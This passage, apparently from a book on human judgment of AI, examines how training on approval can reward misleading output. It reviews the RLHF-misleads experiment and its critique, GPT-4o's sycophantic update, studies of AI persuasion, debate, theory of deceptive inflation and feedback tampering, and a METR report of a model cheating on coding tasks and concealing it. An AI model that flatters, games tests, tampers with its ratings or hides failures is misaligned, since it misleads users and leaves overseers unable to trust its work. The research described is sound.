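Suppose the knee patient puts medical questions to such a system. If c is the share of its answers that are correct, p the share of correct answers she approves and f the share of wrong answers she approves, then

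approval = cp + (1 − c)f.

Suppose a rater approves 80% of a system's correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones. If half the answers are correct, she approves 60% overall. Training could raise her approval to 70% by making 75% of the answers correct. It could also do so by leaving accuracy unchanged but making the wrong answers convincing enough that she approves 60% of them. Counting her approvals can't distinguish the two cases, even though 86% of the answers she approves are correct in the first and only 57% in the second.

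When a system learns to win a person's approval, giving correct answers is a good way to do it if the system can find them and the person can recognise them. If the system has no way to find the right answer, it can win approval only by sounding right.

### An experiment with hurried readers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing to people. They used two tasks with known solutions. In the first, a language model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (very roughly 3,700 words), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Three to five people with no time limit had established the correct answer. In the second, the model wrote a short program, which counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem (34 on average).

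The models were small, with about seven billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. For the questions, the researchers trained with two reward models. One was *task-specific* and imitated people's verdicts on arguments of this kind. The other was *general* and imitated the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from different systems. For programming, the researchers had too few human ratings to train a reward model. A pilot study had shown that evaluators mostly ran two or three simple tests of their own, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests.

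They then hired 35 experienced readers to judge answers to 250 questions about passages, and 10 students who knew the programming language to judge programs written for 250 problems. Some of the answers and programs were produced before RLHF and some after, and the judges didn't know which were which. The readers had three minutes per question and could see the passage, while the students had ten minutes per program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

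| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Share of wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The evaluators approved more answers after RLHF, although the answers were hardly more often correct. In the formula, f rose but c did not. For a fair comparison, the last column counts only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

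The evaluators kept up their effort. The readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and the students spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the task and reward, so the result didn't come from a few gullible people.

Before RLHF, the model often undermined its own wrong answers. It might begin by defending one choice and end up defending the other, or invent irrelevant evidence. After RLHF, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more relevant. One evaluator cited the model's made-up economic statistics as the reason for agreeing with a wrong answer. The programs it wrote after RLHF had more tangled structures, so students who couldn't follow them relied on running tests. One wrong program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full set. The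 pre-RLHF model's program for the same problem passed 58%, but programs like it usually failed the first test an evaluator tried.

These evaluators were poor judges even before RLHF, when they were wrong more than 40% of the time on questions where guessing would give an error rate of 50%. Most people need about a quarter of an hour to read 3,700 words, so in three minutes the evaluators could only skim and had to rely on the argument. The experiment is therefore better evidence about hurried raters than about a careful patient with a week to decide. But companies do collect hurried ratings, and Wen and colleagues note that these often come from anonymous users who spend about a minute on them.

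The researchers also trained the models by rewarding only correct answers and programs that passed every test. Correctness rose this time, and evaluators were far less likely to approve wrong answers than after training on the imperfect rewards. When judging answers to the questions, evaluators were often unsure, because nothing in this training had encouraged the model to explain itself well. So the increase in misleading answers came from what the developers rewarded, not from reinforcement learning itself.

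### A dispute about the set-up

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on this experiment and found problems in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* During training on the questions, the software cut the passages so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to settle the answer in 86% to 88% of cases. The reward models scored arguments about a story without receiving any of its text. When the researchers reran the training, the model learned to give the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

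They then repeated one of the three experiments, with the general reward model, and gave both models the full story. This required a newer language model that could handle long texts, and they also had it reason before answering instead of afterwards. With these changes, which made better answers possible, training on approval raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50%.

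Chandna and colleagues' own check doesn't quite support their claim that the missing text entirely explains the original result. When they shortened the stories again and kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to guessing, but the reward no longer rose while accuracy fell. So the newer model or the new order of reasoning was enough to remove that pattern, and they couldn't afford the further runs that would show which. They also didn't show the new answers to people, so nobody knows how often the improved model's remaining mistakes would convince a hurried reader.

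The programming result is harder to dismiss. The software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense code. But in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a version of their critique for the forum LessWrong, the critics say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws in the rewards were deliberate, because a reward model that can't see the document imitates people with too little time to check a long one. The team also said it had never instructed the model to deceive anyone or rewarded it for doing so. The critics answered that the original paper never mentioned these limits and presented the training as standard practice.

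I think both sides are partly right. The original experiment combined a realistic condition, a rater who can't check the facts, with a much less realistic one, a system that can't read the passage. It shows that people approve many more wrong answers when training can improve only how an answer sounds, but it gives little idea of how large the effect would be in a capable system with access to the facts. The critics accept that training on people's ratings creates an incentive to mislead them, and that it has already had this effect in a product that millions of people used.

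### The flattering update to ChatGPT

The problem in that product was *sycophancy*, or telling people what they want to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, the model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, that the company finished releasing on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

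OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. The company thinks the new signal, combined with other changes that had each looked beneficial separately, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It calls this an early assessment, and it did not publish an experiment that separates the causes.

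Before the release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Its automated evaluations also generally looked good, though none measured sycophancy. Some of its expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Despite this, the company released the update because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

The users may have judged each answer much as they would have judged a friend's encouragement. A warm reply can be exactly what a nervous person needs. But a user rating a single answer doesn't know what the model would have said if her plan had been bad, so her thumbs-up can't reflect whether the model encourages everyone, whatever they propose. A tester who reads hundreds of conversations is more likely to notice that pattern.

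OpenAI promised to evaluate models for sycophancy before release and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when user tests look good. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it had also said that a single default personality couldn't suit all of the 500 million people using ChatGPT each week. That is true, but it doesn't address the harm flattery can do, because a user who wants more flattery than the default provides may be the person flattery harms most.

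### When people like the advice that makes them behave worse

OpenAI's account doesn't establish that flattery changes what people do. The best evidence that it does comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first found that, on ordinary requests for advice, 11 widely used models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do about 48% more often than people did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had decided that the writer was in the wrong in every post, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

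In their most realistic experiment, 800 Americans recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with an AI system over eight rounds of messages. The system endorsed what half of them had done and disapproved of what the other half had done. On a seven-point scale, people who had talked to the flattering system rated themselves about one point more in the right than the others did, and about half a point less willing to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour. Even so, they rated its replies as better, trusted it more and were about 13% more inclined to use it again.

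The effects were larger when 1,605 other people imagined themselves in conflicts taken from the forum. Whether people thought the reply came from a person or a machine made no detectable difference to these effects, even though they trusted the machine less. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattering ones.

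To apply the fuller-information standard, we would need to know whether people who understood the conflict better would still approve of the flattering advice. The experiment offers an indirect clue, because flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which is the information someone in a quarrel is most likely to lack. Participants still often described the flattering system as "objective" or "fair", and people who thought their adviser was objective moved further toward its advice.

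Someone who stops apologising hasn't necessarily made a mistake, though. A crowd had judged the person to be in the wrong in the imagined conflicts, but nobody heard the other side of the real ones, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The experiment also had no neutral condition, because people tended to read neutral replies as support. We know that the two kinds of advice had different effects, but not how either compares with no advice. Flattery may have hardened people's views, or disapproval may have softened them.

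### Flattery that still informs

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, compared decisions made with and without AI advice. They gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how much to give to a stranger and how to update a probability. Each person said which way she was leaning, then decided either alone or after talking to a chatbot.

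The chatbot was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise a consideration if that consideration supported the person's leaning. Even so, the choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than without the chatbot. Of the 249 researchers surveyed for the paper, 82% had expected the conversations to make people's views more extreme. Where a decision had a correct answer, people who used the chatbot were also more accurate, by 0.12 standard deviations.

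A flatterer can evidently be useful if she knows things her listener doesn't. The chatbot mostly offered arguments for the user's own side, but it also mentioned considerations they had overlooked. When the researchers instructed it to be much more sycophantic, this benefit shrank, and people's choices were neither clearly closer together nor further apart than without the chatbot.

The gain in accuracy is more important than the two groups moving closer together, because groups can do that without getting closer to the truth, as with the deliberative polls. The gain is small and applies only to the decisions with a correct answer. In the other decisions, people were more confident that they had chosen well, but confidence also rose in the experiment on personal conflicts, where it probably did some harm. Someone working out a probability also has much less reason to want a particular answer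 than someone who is angry with her sister.

Experiments have produced different results on how much flattery people want. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports that 500 people talked briefly to a flattering, a neutral and a challenging system, then picked one to continue with. The flattering one was chosen 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. But people who chose it mostly said it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, and they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people rated their extremely sycophantic chatbot as less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Perhaps people like a moderate amount of agreement and find more of it irritating or easy to see through. If so, a company that follows its users' preferences would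 stop well short of constant praise, though it might still flatter them more than is good for them.

The users who said they felt understood weren't necessarily wrong. A lonely person may want company more than advice, even when fully informed. But she is mistaken if she takes feeling understood as a sign that the advice is sound.

### How persuasive AI systems have become

A flatterer pushes people the way they already lean, but AI systems can also change people's minds. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) examined what makes these systems persuasive. About 77,000 people in Britain each discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. The researchers varied the models' training and the persuasive strategies in their instructions. Some models learned from examples of successful persuasion, while others used a reward model to select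 the reply it predicted would persuade best. The researchers also counted the factual claims in each conversation and checked their accuracy.

Training of this kind increased persuasiveness by up to 51%, and instructions increased it by up to 27%. The models became more persuasive largely by making more factual claims, but the changes that made them more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. This doesn't mean that the false claims themselves persuaded people. The researchers assigned the instructions at random, so we can be confident that some instructions worked better than others, but an instruction to give more facts may also change a reply's tone and structure.

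Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, then compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and debaters who had competed at world championships. The experts were less persuasive even when they chose their own issues, did research beforehand, practised for hours and could win bonuses of £1,000. In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as canvassers from a fundraising firm at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children.

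The AI's advantage again seemed to come from how much information it provided. After coaching, human experts could match an AI system limited to human writing speed and message length. These exchanges were all in text, so canvassers may be more persuasive in person than the results suggest.

People can be persuaded without being misled. Many donors to a children's charity, for example, would probably still endorse their gift after learning more about it. But claims are harder to check when they come quickly. If a system makes 20 claims in a few minutes, and each independently has a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is only about one in eight. A patient considering knee surgery could look up one doubtful claim, but she won't look up all 20, and she doesn't know which ones (two, on average) are false. If the same skill can make a good and a bad operation sound equally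 attractive, her feeling convinced is very weak evidence that her adviser has recommended the good one.

### Whether time and criticism help

The experiment by Wen and colleagues gives some reason to think more time would help with the questions, because people without a time limit had produced the correct answers by reading the passage. Extra time should help whenever the evidence is available and the judge knows how to use it. It would probably help less with the programs. The students already spent more than nine of their ten minutes on each one, and the later programs passed the simple tests the students tended to write, so another ten minutes of similar tests wouldn't have exposed the errors.

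A critic can help by showing the judge where to look. In 2024, researchers at OpenAI led by Nat McAleese trained a model to find mistakes in code that another model had written. On naturally occurring mistakes, reviewers preferred its criticisms to those of human experts 63% of the time. But it also reported faults that didn't exist, and a judge who believes these may reject a good program. People working with the critic reported fewer false faults than the critic alone and found about as many real ones. Wen and colleagues pointed out in the same year that most research on such assistance hadn't tested it on errors that look convincing.

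### Debate between AI systems

Someone who distrusts her adviser can also find a second adviser to argue against him. In a *debate*, two AI systems defend opposite answers and a less knowledgeable judge decides between them. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. We can express this with the formula that reward models use. Let t be the advantage that an argument gets from being true, and let s be each debater's skill:

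P(judge chooses the true answer) = 1 / (1 + e^−(t + s_true − s_false)).

If the debaters are equally skilled, only t matters, and with t = 1 the judge is right about 73% of the time. If the debater defending the false answer is two points more skilled than her opponent, that figure falls to 27%. A patient with a single adviser is in an even worse position, because nobody offsets the adviser's skill.

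In an early trial in 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that short, two-turn debates did not help people answer hard questions about stories from the same collection that Wen and colleagues later used. Akbir Khan and colleagues had more success in 2024, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Their judges saw only the arguments, not the story, and a tool marked whether each quotation came from the text. Human judges chose correctly 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they had only the question and the two answers. Judges also did better when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, the opposite of what Wen and colleagues found with a single persuader. More persuasive debaters find better quotations, and the text contains more good quotations supporting the correct answer.

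These two experiments differ in their models, judges and rewards, so we can't attribute the whole difference in accuracy to the opponent. The quotation tool also matters, because it rules out invented evidence, which was one of the most effective tricks in the other experiment. A debater can still quote selectively, but her opponent can quote the lines she left out.

Questions about a story can be answered from the text, and few readers care what the answer is. Salman Rahman and colleagues tested debate on harder cases in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), using claims about COVID-19 and climate change. People judged the claims 4% to 10% more accurately after a debate than after hearing from a single AI adviser. The benefit was largest, at up to 15%, among people whose beliefs were already mainstream. It was only about 5% among sceptics who began by misjudging the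 claims, though they most needed correcting.

Other results from 2025 show where debate stops working. Joshua Engels and colleagues had weaker AI systems oversee stronger ones in four games, and rated the players on the Elo scale used in chess. When the stronger system was 400 points ahead, a lead that would give a chess player about 91% of the points, they estimated that oversight would succeed about 52% of the time in the debate game and less than 14% of the time in the other three. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, by Andrea Wynn and colleagues, found that models discussing a problem together sometimes abandon a correct answer because another model has argued well for a wrong one and they tend towards agreement.

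Debate also depends on somebody being able to find the flaw. A system can build an argument with hundreds of steps, one of which is wrong, without either debater knowing which. An honest opponent may be sure that the conclusion is false but unable to show the judge where the error is. Researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments* problem, and some have designed stricter forms of debate in which a system can't win by making an argument too complicated to check. Their mathematical guarantees rest on assumptions about what the debaters can compute, so these designs still need testing with human judges.

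A patient could get some protection against a persuasive adviser by asking one AI system to argue for her operation and another to argue against it. This would work best for factual questions, such as how often artificial joints become infected, where one of the systems can cite a source she can read. It would help much less in deciding whether fifteen years of hill walking are worth twelve painful weeks of recovery, because she would still have to weigh the two even if the systems agreed on every fact.

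## Evaluations in which the judge sees a misleading picture

A judge can reason carefully from everything she sees and still be wrong, because someone else has influenced what she sees. This can easily happen when an organisation supplies the figures by which others judge it. More time would have helped the hurried readers who approved so many wrong answers, since they had the passage in front of them, but it doesn't help a judge if the evidence that would correct her is missing.

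### A hospital that reported its own waiting times

In 2013 the director of the Phoenix hospital system, run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), made faster access to primary care her "Wildly Important Goal". In her self-assessment for that financial year, she claimed that 50% of new patients had received an appointment within 14 days, up from 32% the year before. The self-assessment counted towards her performance rating, which earned her a 1.5% pay rise and an award of $8,495.

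Inspectors later sampled completed appointments and searched the records for the earliest sign that each patient had wanted care. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Alleged Patient Deaths, Patient Wait Times, and Scheduling Practices* (2014) counted from that date and estimated that only 16% of new patients had an appointment within 14 days in August 2013, the month on which the director had based her figure. The estimate for the whole financial year was 13%. The VA cancelled the pay rise and the award.

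The VA Office of Inspector General's interim report *Review of Patient Wait Times, Scheduling Practices, and Alleged Patient Deaths* (2014), published that May, compared official and actual waits for the same 226 patients. Officially they had waited 24 days on average, and 43% had waited more than 14 days. The inspectors found an average wait of 115 days, with 84% waiting more than 14 days.

Most of the difference arose because an official wait began only when staff created an appointment or put the patient on the electronic waiting list. The inspectors found over 3,500 veterans who were waiting for appointments but weren't on that list, so none of their waiting counted. The inspectors' own samples also left out people who were still waiting. However, at least a quarter of the 226 patients had received some care while they waited, for example in the emergency department. The inspectors examined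 the records of 3,409 patients and found 28 with clinically significant delays in care. Six of the 28 had died, but the inspectors couldn't conclude that delays had caused any deaths.

Trying to meet the target could also make the service worse. Doctors' pay depended partly on how soon they had a free appointment, and the inspectors pointed out that a doctor could score well by leaving appointments unfilled and so seeing fewer patients.

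Anyone who took the 50% figure at face value had good reason to reward the director. An analyst at the hospital who had more information wrote in July 2013 that it was unfair to call the results a success when veterans spent weeks on a list before anyone phoned to schedule their first appointment.

### The hand that seemed to hold a ball

An AI system can also mislead its judge without anyone intending it. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used RLHF to train simulated robots, with people comparing short video clips instead of written answers. This often worked well. One robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour.

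OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball but learned to place itself between the ball and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. A real grasp could have looked much the same from that angle, so the raters weren't being careless. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth.

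### True return and apparent return

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what happens when developers use RLHF but the judge sees only part of what the AI system does. The *true return* of a sequence of events is its total value to her. She doesn't know exactly what happened, so she considers every sequence that could have produced what she sees. Her rating reflects their average value, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is:

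apparent return = Σ (probability she gives the sequence) × (true return of the sequence).

Ordinary RLHF treats her ratings as if she had seen everything, so it trains the system to maximise *apparent* return. Her *overestimation* is the amount by which the apparent return exceeds the true return, and her *underestimation* is the amount by which it falls short. If work worth 6 looks like 4 to her, she underestimates it by 2 and overestimates it by 0.

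Lang and colleagues compare the behaviour that training produces with the behaviour that would truly be best for the judge. The trained system shows *deceptive inflation* if both of these conditions hold:

- the judge overestimates it more, on average, than she would the best behaviour; and
- its average apparent return is higher.

A system's behaviour shows *overjustification* if the judge underestimates its return less than she underestimates that of the best behaviour, but its true return is lower. The term is meant to describe a system that puts effort into looking good at the expense of real performance.

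Scott Emmons, a co-author of the paper, explained both ideas to Filan in *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* with an example from his childhood. His parents told him to clean the house when he wanted to play outside. Sweeping the dirt under the couch would be deceptive inflation. Carrying the broom through the living room so his parents could see him working would be overjustification, because it would slow the cleaning and disturb them while they were trying to watch television.

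These definitions of deception don't require intent, so they are broader than the ordinary meaning of the word. Emmons told Filan that a system counts as deceptive if it simply learns by trial and error to do things that give people false beliefs and earn it higher ratings. The robot hand could therefore qualify even if it had no awareness of being watched.

Lang and colleagues prove that if the truly best behaviour doesn't look best, and the best-looking behaviour isn't truly best, then training for appearance must lead to deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof assumes that the same sequence of events always looks the same to the judge. It starts from the fact that

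apparent return − true return = overestimation − underestimation.

The trained system looks better than the best behaviour but is worse, so the left side must be larger for it. That is possible only if overestimation has gone up or underestimation has gone down. If overestimation has gone up, the system shows deceptive inflation, because it also looks better. If underestimation has gone down, the system shows overjustification, because it is also worse.

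### Honest work that looks worse than a hidden failure

Suppose the knee patient asks an AI system to search her medical records for anything that would make surgery risky, and she sees only its summary. The system can search everything and report that two scans were unreadable, which is worth 6 to her. Or it can stop halfway and write a tidy summary that doesn't mention this, which is worth 1.

From similar summaries she has seen before, she thinks that half of those that admit to gaps come from a thorough search, worth 6, and half from a careless one, worth 2, so the honest summary looks to her to be worth 4. She thinks that 80% of tidy summaries come from a complete search, worth 6, and 20% from an abandoned one, worth 1, so a tidy summary looks to her to be worth 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 1 = 5.

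| What the system does | True return | Apparent return | Overestimation | Underestimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches everything, admits gaps | 6 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Gives up, writes a tidy summary | 1 | 5 | 4 | 0 |

She rates the abandoned search higher, although it gives her 5 units less real value. Her estimate of 80% may have been accurate when she made it. But once training rewards tidy summaries, more of them will come from abandoned searches, much as polishing made the clinics' brochures less informative.

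This is deceptive inflation, because her overestimation rises from 0 to 4 and the apparent return rises from 4 to 5. It also meets the formal definition of overjustification, because her underestimation falls from 2 to 0 while the true return falls from 6 to 1. The system hasn't put any effort into showing good work to her, so the formal definition is broader than the idea behind it.

For a clearer case of overjustification, suppose the system could also do the full search and attach a record of every page it read. The record convinces her but takes her an evening to read, so the option's actual and apparent value are both 5.5. She would now approve this option. She would lose half a unit compared with the best option but be far better off than with the abandoned search. Filan suggests that someone who worries that an AI system is doing something wrong might even welcome overjustification,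 because it keeps them informed. That seems reasonable when the loss is this small.

### How suspicious to be

The patient can also reverse her original choice by thinking harder about what a tidy summary may hide. If p is the probability that it comes from a complete search, it should look like

6p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 5p.

This falls below 4 when p is less than 0.6. So if she learns that half of all tidy summaries come from abandoned searches, she will value a tidy summary at 3.5 and prefer the honest one.

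Too much suspicion causes problems too. A system that searched everything and found no gaps would also look like 3.5, so training would push it to prove how hard it had worked. Lang and colleagues illustrate both mistakes with an AI system that installs software while its user sees only a log. In one example, the user trusts a log that shows no errors, which teaches the system to hide failures. In the other, a successful installation normally leaves no message, and a user who is too suspicious of this silence teaches the system to produce a long log that she would rather not read.

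If the judge knew exactly how the system tends to behave, understood its surroundings and reasoned perfectly, apparent and true returns would be equal on average. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic. The patient would already have to know how often the system gives up on searches, which is what she hoped to learn from the summary.

### When ratings can't reveal what the judge values

Developers can instead try to correct for what the patient couldn't see. Suppose they know that she thinks 80% of tidy summaries come from complete searches. They have also shown her some complete searches in full, and she valued those at 6. If v is the value to her of an abandoned search, they can work it out from her rating of 5:

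5 = 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × v, so v = 1.

They can then train the system to treat an abandoned search as worth 1, even though she rated its summary 5.

But if she has never seen the search behind a tidy summary, they know only that 0.8 times the value of a complete search plus 0.2 times the value of an abandoned one equals 5. Values of 6 and 1 fit, as do 5 and 5, or 4 and 9. If the values were 4 and 9, abandoning the search halfway would be the best thing the system could do. Asking her to rate another million tidy summaries wouldn't help, because all these pairs of values predict the same ratings.

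Lang and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Ratings leave an ambiguity whenever one could change the values of what happened without changing the average value behind anything the judge might see. They ignore changes that add the same amount to everything, since these don't affect which option is best. They also assume that the value of a sequence is the sum of the values of the situations in it, which can sometimes remove the ambiguity. If the same situation occurs in several sequences that look different to the judge, its value has to fit her ratings of all of them. This is enough to recover her values in the example with the long log, but not in the one with hidden errors.

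They also tested the correction using a simulated judge whose beliefs they knew exactly. Ordinary RLHF chose the wrong behaviour in four cases, and the corrected version chose the best behaviour in three of them. It failed in the fourth because ambiguity remained. Ambiguity also remained in one of the three successes, and the researchers put that success down to luck.

Developers don't know real people's beliefs so precisely, and those beliefs vary from person to person. This matters less when there is no ambiguity, because small mistakes about the judge's beliefs then cause only small mistakes about her values. When there is ambiguity, the most direct remedy is to let the judge see more. The white lines did this for the people rating the robot hand, and the search for each patient's first request did the same in Phoenix.

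### Systems that can change their own ratings

In the cases so far, the judge's ratings reached the training process unchanged. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) studies *feedback tampering*, in which a system interferes with the feedback itself. If a system can raise its ratings this way, ordinary training may teach it to do so instead of doing its job.

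Suppose a system can do useful work, which its supervisor rates 3, or tamper with its ratings, which she rates 0. Tampering adds 10 to the next rating the system receives. In ordinary training, the system receives a rating for the action it has just taken, so useful work scores 3 and tampering scores 10. The system learns to tamper even though the supervisor disapproves of tampering.

*Decoupled approval* separates the action the system takes from the action the supervisor rates. The system picks two actions independently, carries out one, and asks the supervisor to rate the other. It learns only from that rating.

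Suppose the system picks each action half the time. When it asks about useful work, it receives a rating of 3 if it didn't tamper and 13 if it did, averaging 8. When it asks about tampering, it receives 0 or 10, averaging 5. Tampering has raised both averages by 5, so useful work is still ahead by 3, as it should be.

The effect is similar to asking permission before acting, when the action can't yet have influenced the answer. But the supervisor doesn't have to reply before every step or recognise every form of tampering. Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world designed for studying tampering. Systems with ordinary training tampered, while those with decoupled approval did their tasks well without tampering.

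The guarantee depends on tampering affecting all ratings equally. If tampering added 10 to the rating only when the question was about tampering, then tampering would average 5 and useful work 3, and the system would learn to tamper. If tampering replaced every rating with the same number, no method could learn anything from the ratings. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that many realistic kinds of tampering don't fit their assumption.

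They also assume that the supervisor knows enough to rate actions accurately. Decoupled approval can protect an accurate rating from interference, but it can't correct one based on a misleading picture, so the patient would still give the tidy summary a 5.

### A test result that depends on how cheating counts

In June 2026 METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR tried to estimate the model's *50% time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes half the time. It used over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

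The model often cheated, by exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies the task didn't allow. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. According to METR (2026), the result depended heavily on how it scored these attempts.

| How METR counts cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
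| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate the model, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. But any cheating that METR missed counted as success under all three rules, so even 11.3 hours may be too high. METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

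At least one task had a hidden set of tests, which suggests that a program scored some of the work. The cheating is therefore better evidence of the weaknesses of automatic scoring than of how easily a system can fool people. Checking only whether the tests pass doesn't establish whether the model solved the problem. METR could look at how the model had obtained its result, so it had better information than the scoring program.

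METR also relied on long-term trends and benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, which led it to believe that the model's abilities in software and research were not far beyond those of other leading models. But like the Phoenix waiting times, those scores came from the organisation under evaluation. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says it didn't change any conclusions as a result, but warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

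The model also sometimes concealed its misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that it and OpenAI had noticed these problems, since this suggests that they would also notice more dangerous tendencies. It says it could become *more* worried if future models showed far fewer problems. A clean record could mean that a model behaves well or that it has learned to avoid detection.

METR thinks it is a good sign that OpenAI avoids training its models against their *chain of thought*, the reasoning they write out while working on a problem. Penalising bad intentions there could teach a model to stop writing them down. METR says a traditional pre-release test can't establish whether a model has improved or has just become better at hiding its misbehaviour, because that would require deep access to the company's internal systems.

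## When the judge's own standards are changed

An inspector who doubts a hospital's reported waiting times can check the records, because she still wants to know how long patients waited. More evidence helps much less when the judge's idea of what is worth having has changed.

Suppose the hospital tells the knee patient that it can't afford to operate on her. For a year she misses the hills badly. By the third year she says that hill-walking mostly meant getting wet, and when the hospital finally offers her the operation, she turns it down. She knows how rarely joints become infected and how far she could walk with a new one, and nobody has deceived her, but she no longer wants to walk far. By the fuller-information standard, her refusal seems to be right, even though she stopped wanting the operation because she was denied it.

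She could also learn what changed her tastes. That might make her doubt them, but she might reply that everyone's tastes come from somewhere. Learning the cause of a preference corrects it only if the person already cares how her preferences came about.

### The fox and the grapes

Elster (1983), in *Sour Grapes*, named this kind of change *adaptive preference formation*, after the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster was criticizing a form of utilitarianism that judges social choices by how well they satisfy people's wants. On that view, the fox loses nothing if he is denied the grapes, since he doesn't want them. But he thinks they are sour only because he is convinced he can't have them, so his opinion of them can hardly justify keeping them from him.

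In La Fontaine's version, which Elster quotes, the grapes look ripe and the fox is almost dying of hunger. This fox has a false belief, and tasting one grape would correct it. The knee patient's case is harder because she has no false belief about hills. She is like a fox who agrees that the grapes are sweet but no longer likes sweet things.

We can't object to every preference that people fit to their circumstances. Someone who is five feet tall does well to stop longing for a career in professional basketball. Bruckner's *In defense of adaptive preferences* argues that many preferences that philosophers have dismissed as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing.

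Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences*, attributes the problem to *covert influence*, which means that the person can't be aware of the true explanation for their preference. If the fox realised that he calls the grapes sour because he can't reach them, calling them sour would stop consoling him. Colburn contrasts this with *character planning*, in which someone sets out to change what she wants. A patient who knows that she will never have the operation might take up gardening to stop pining for the hills. She may end up with the same tastes as the patient who drifted into them, but she chose them herself.

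### People who accept deprivation

Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum object that if people in severe poverty learn to expect little, a government that asks only whether they are satisfied may conclude that they need nothing. Their *capability approach* instead assesses people's lives by what they are actually able to do and be. Breakey's *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* separates their objection from Elster's complaint that adaptive preferences aren't autonomous.

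Nussbaum holds that some existing preferences are a bad basis for social policy. Her list of the things most central to a human life includes some that many women in the past didn't want for themselves and some that many women still don't pursue.

According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, the philosopher Serene Khader wants to define harmful preferences without implying that the oppressed people who hold them can't choose for themselves. She thinks the problem with these preferences is that they don't lead to a flourishing life. She contrasts her view with Nussbaum's and Susan Okin's, which she thinks portray women as mere victims of backward cultures.

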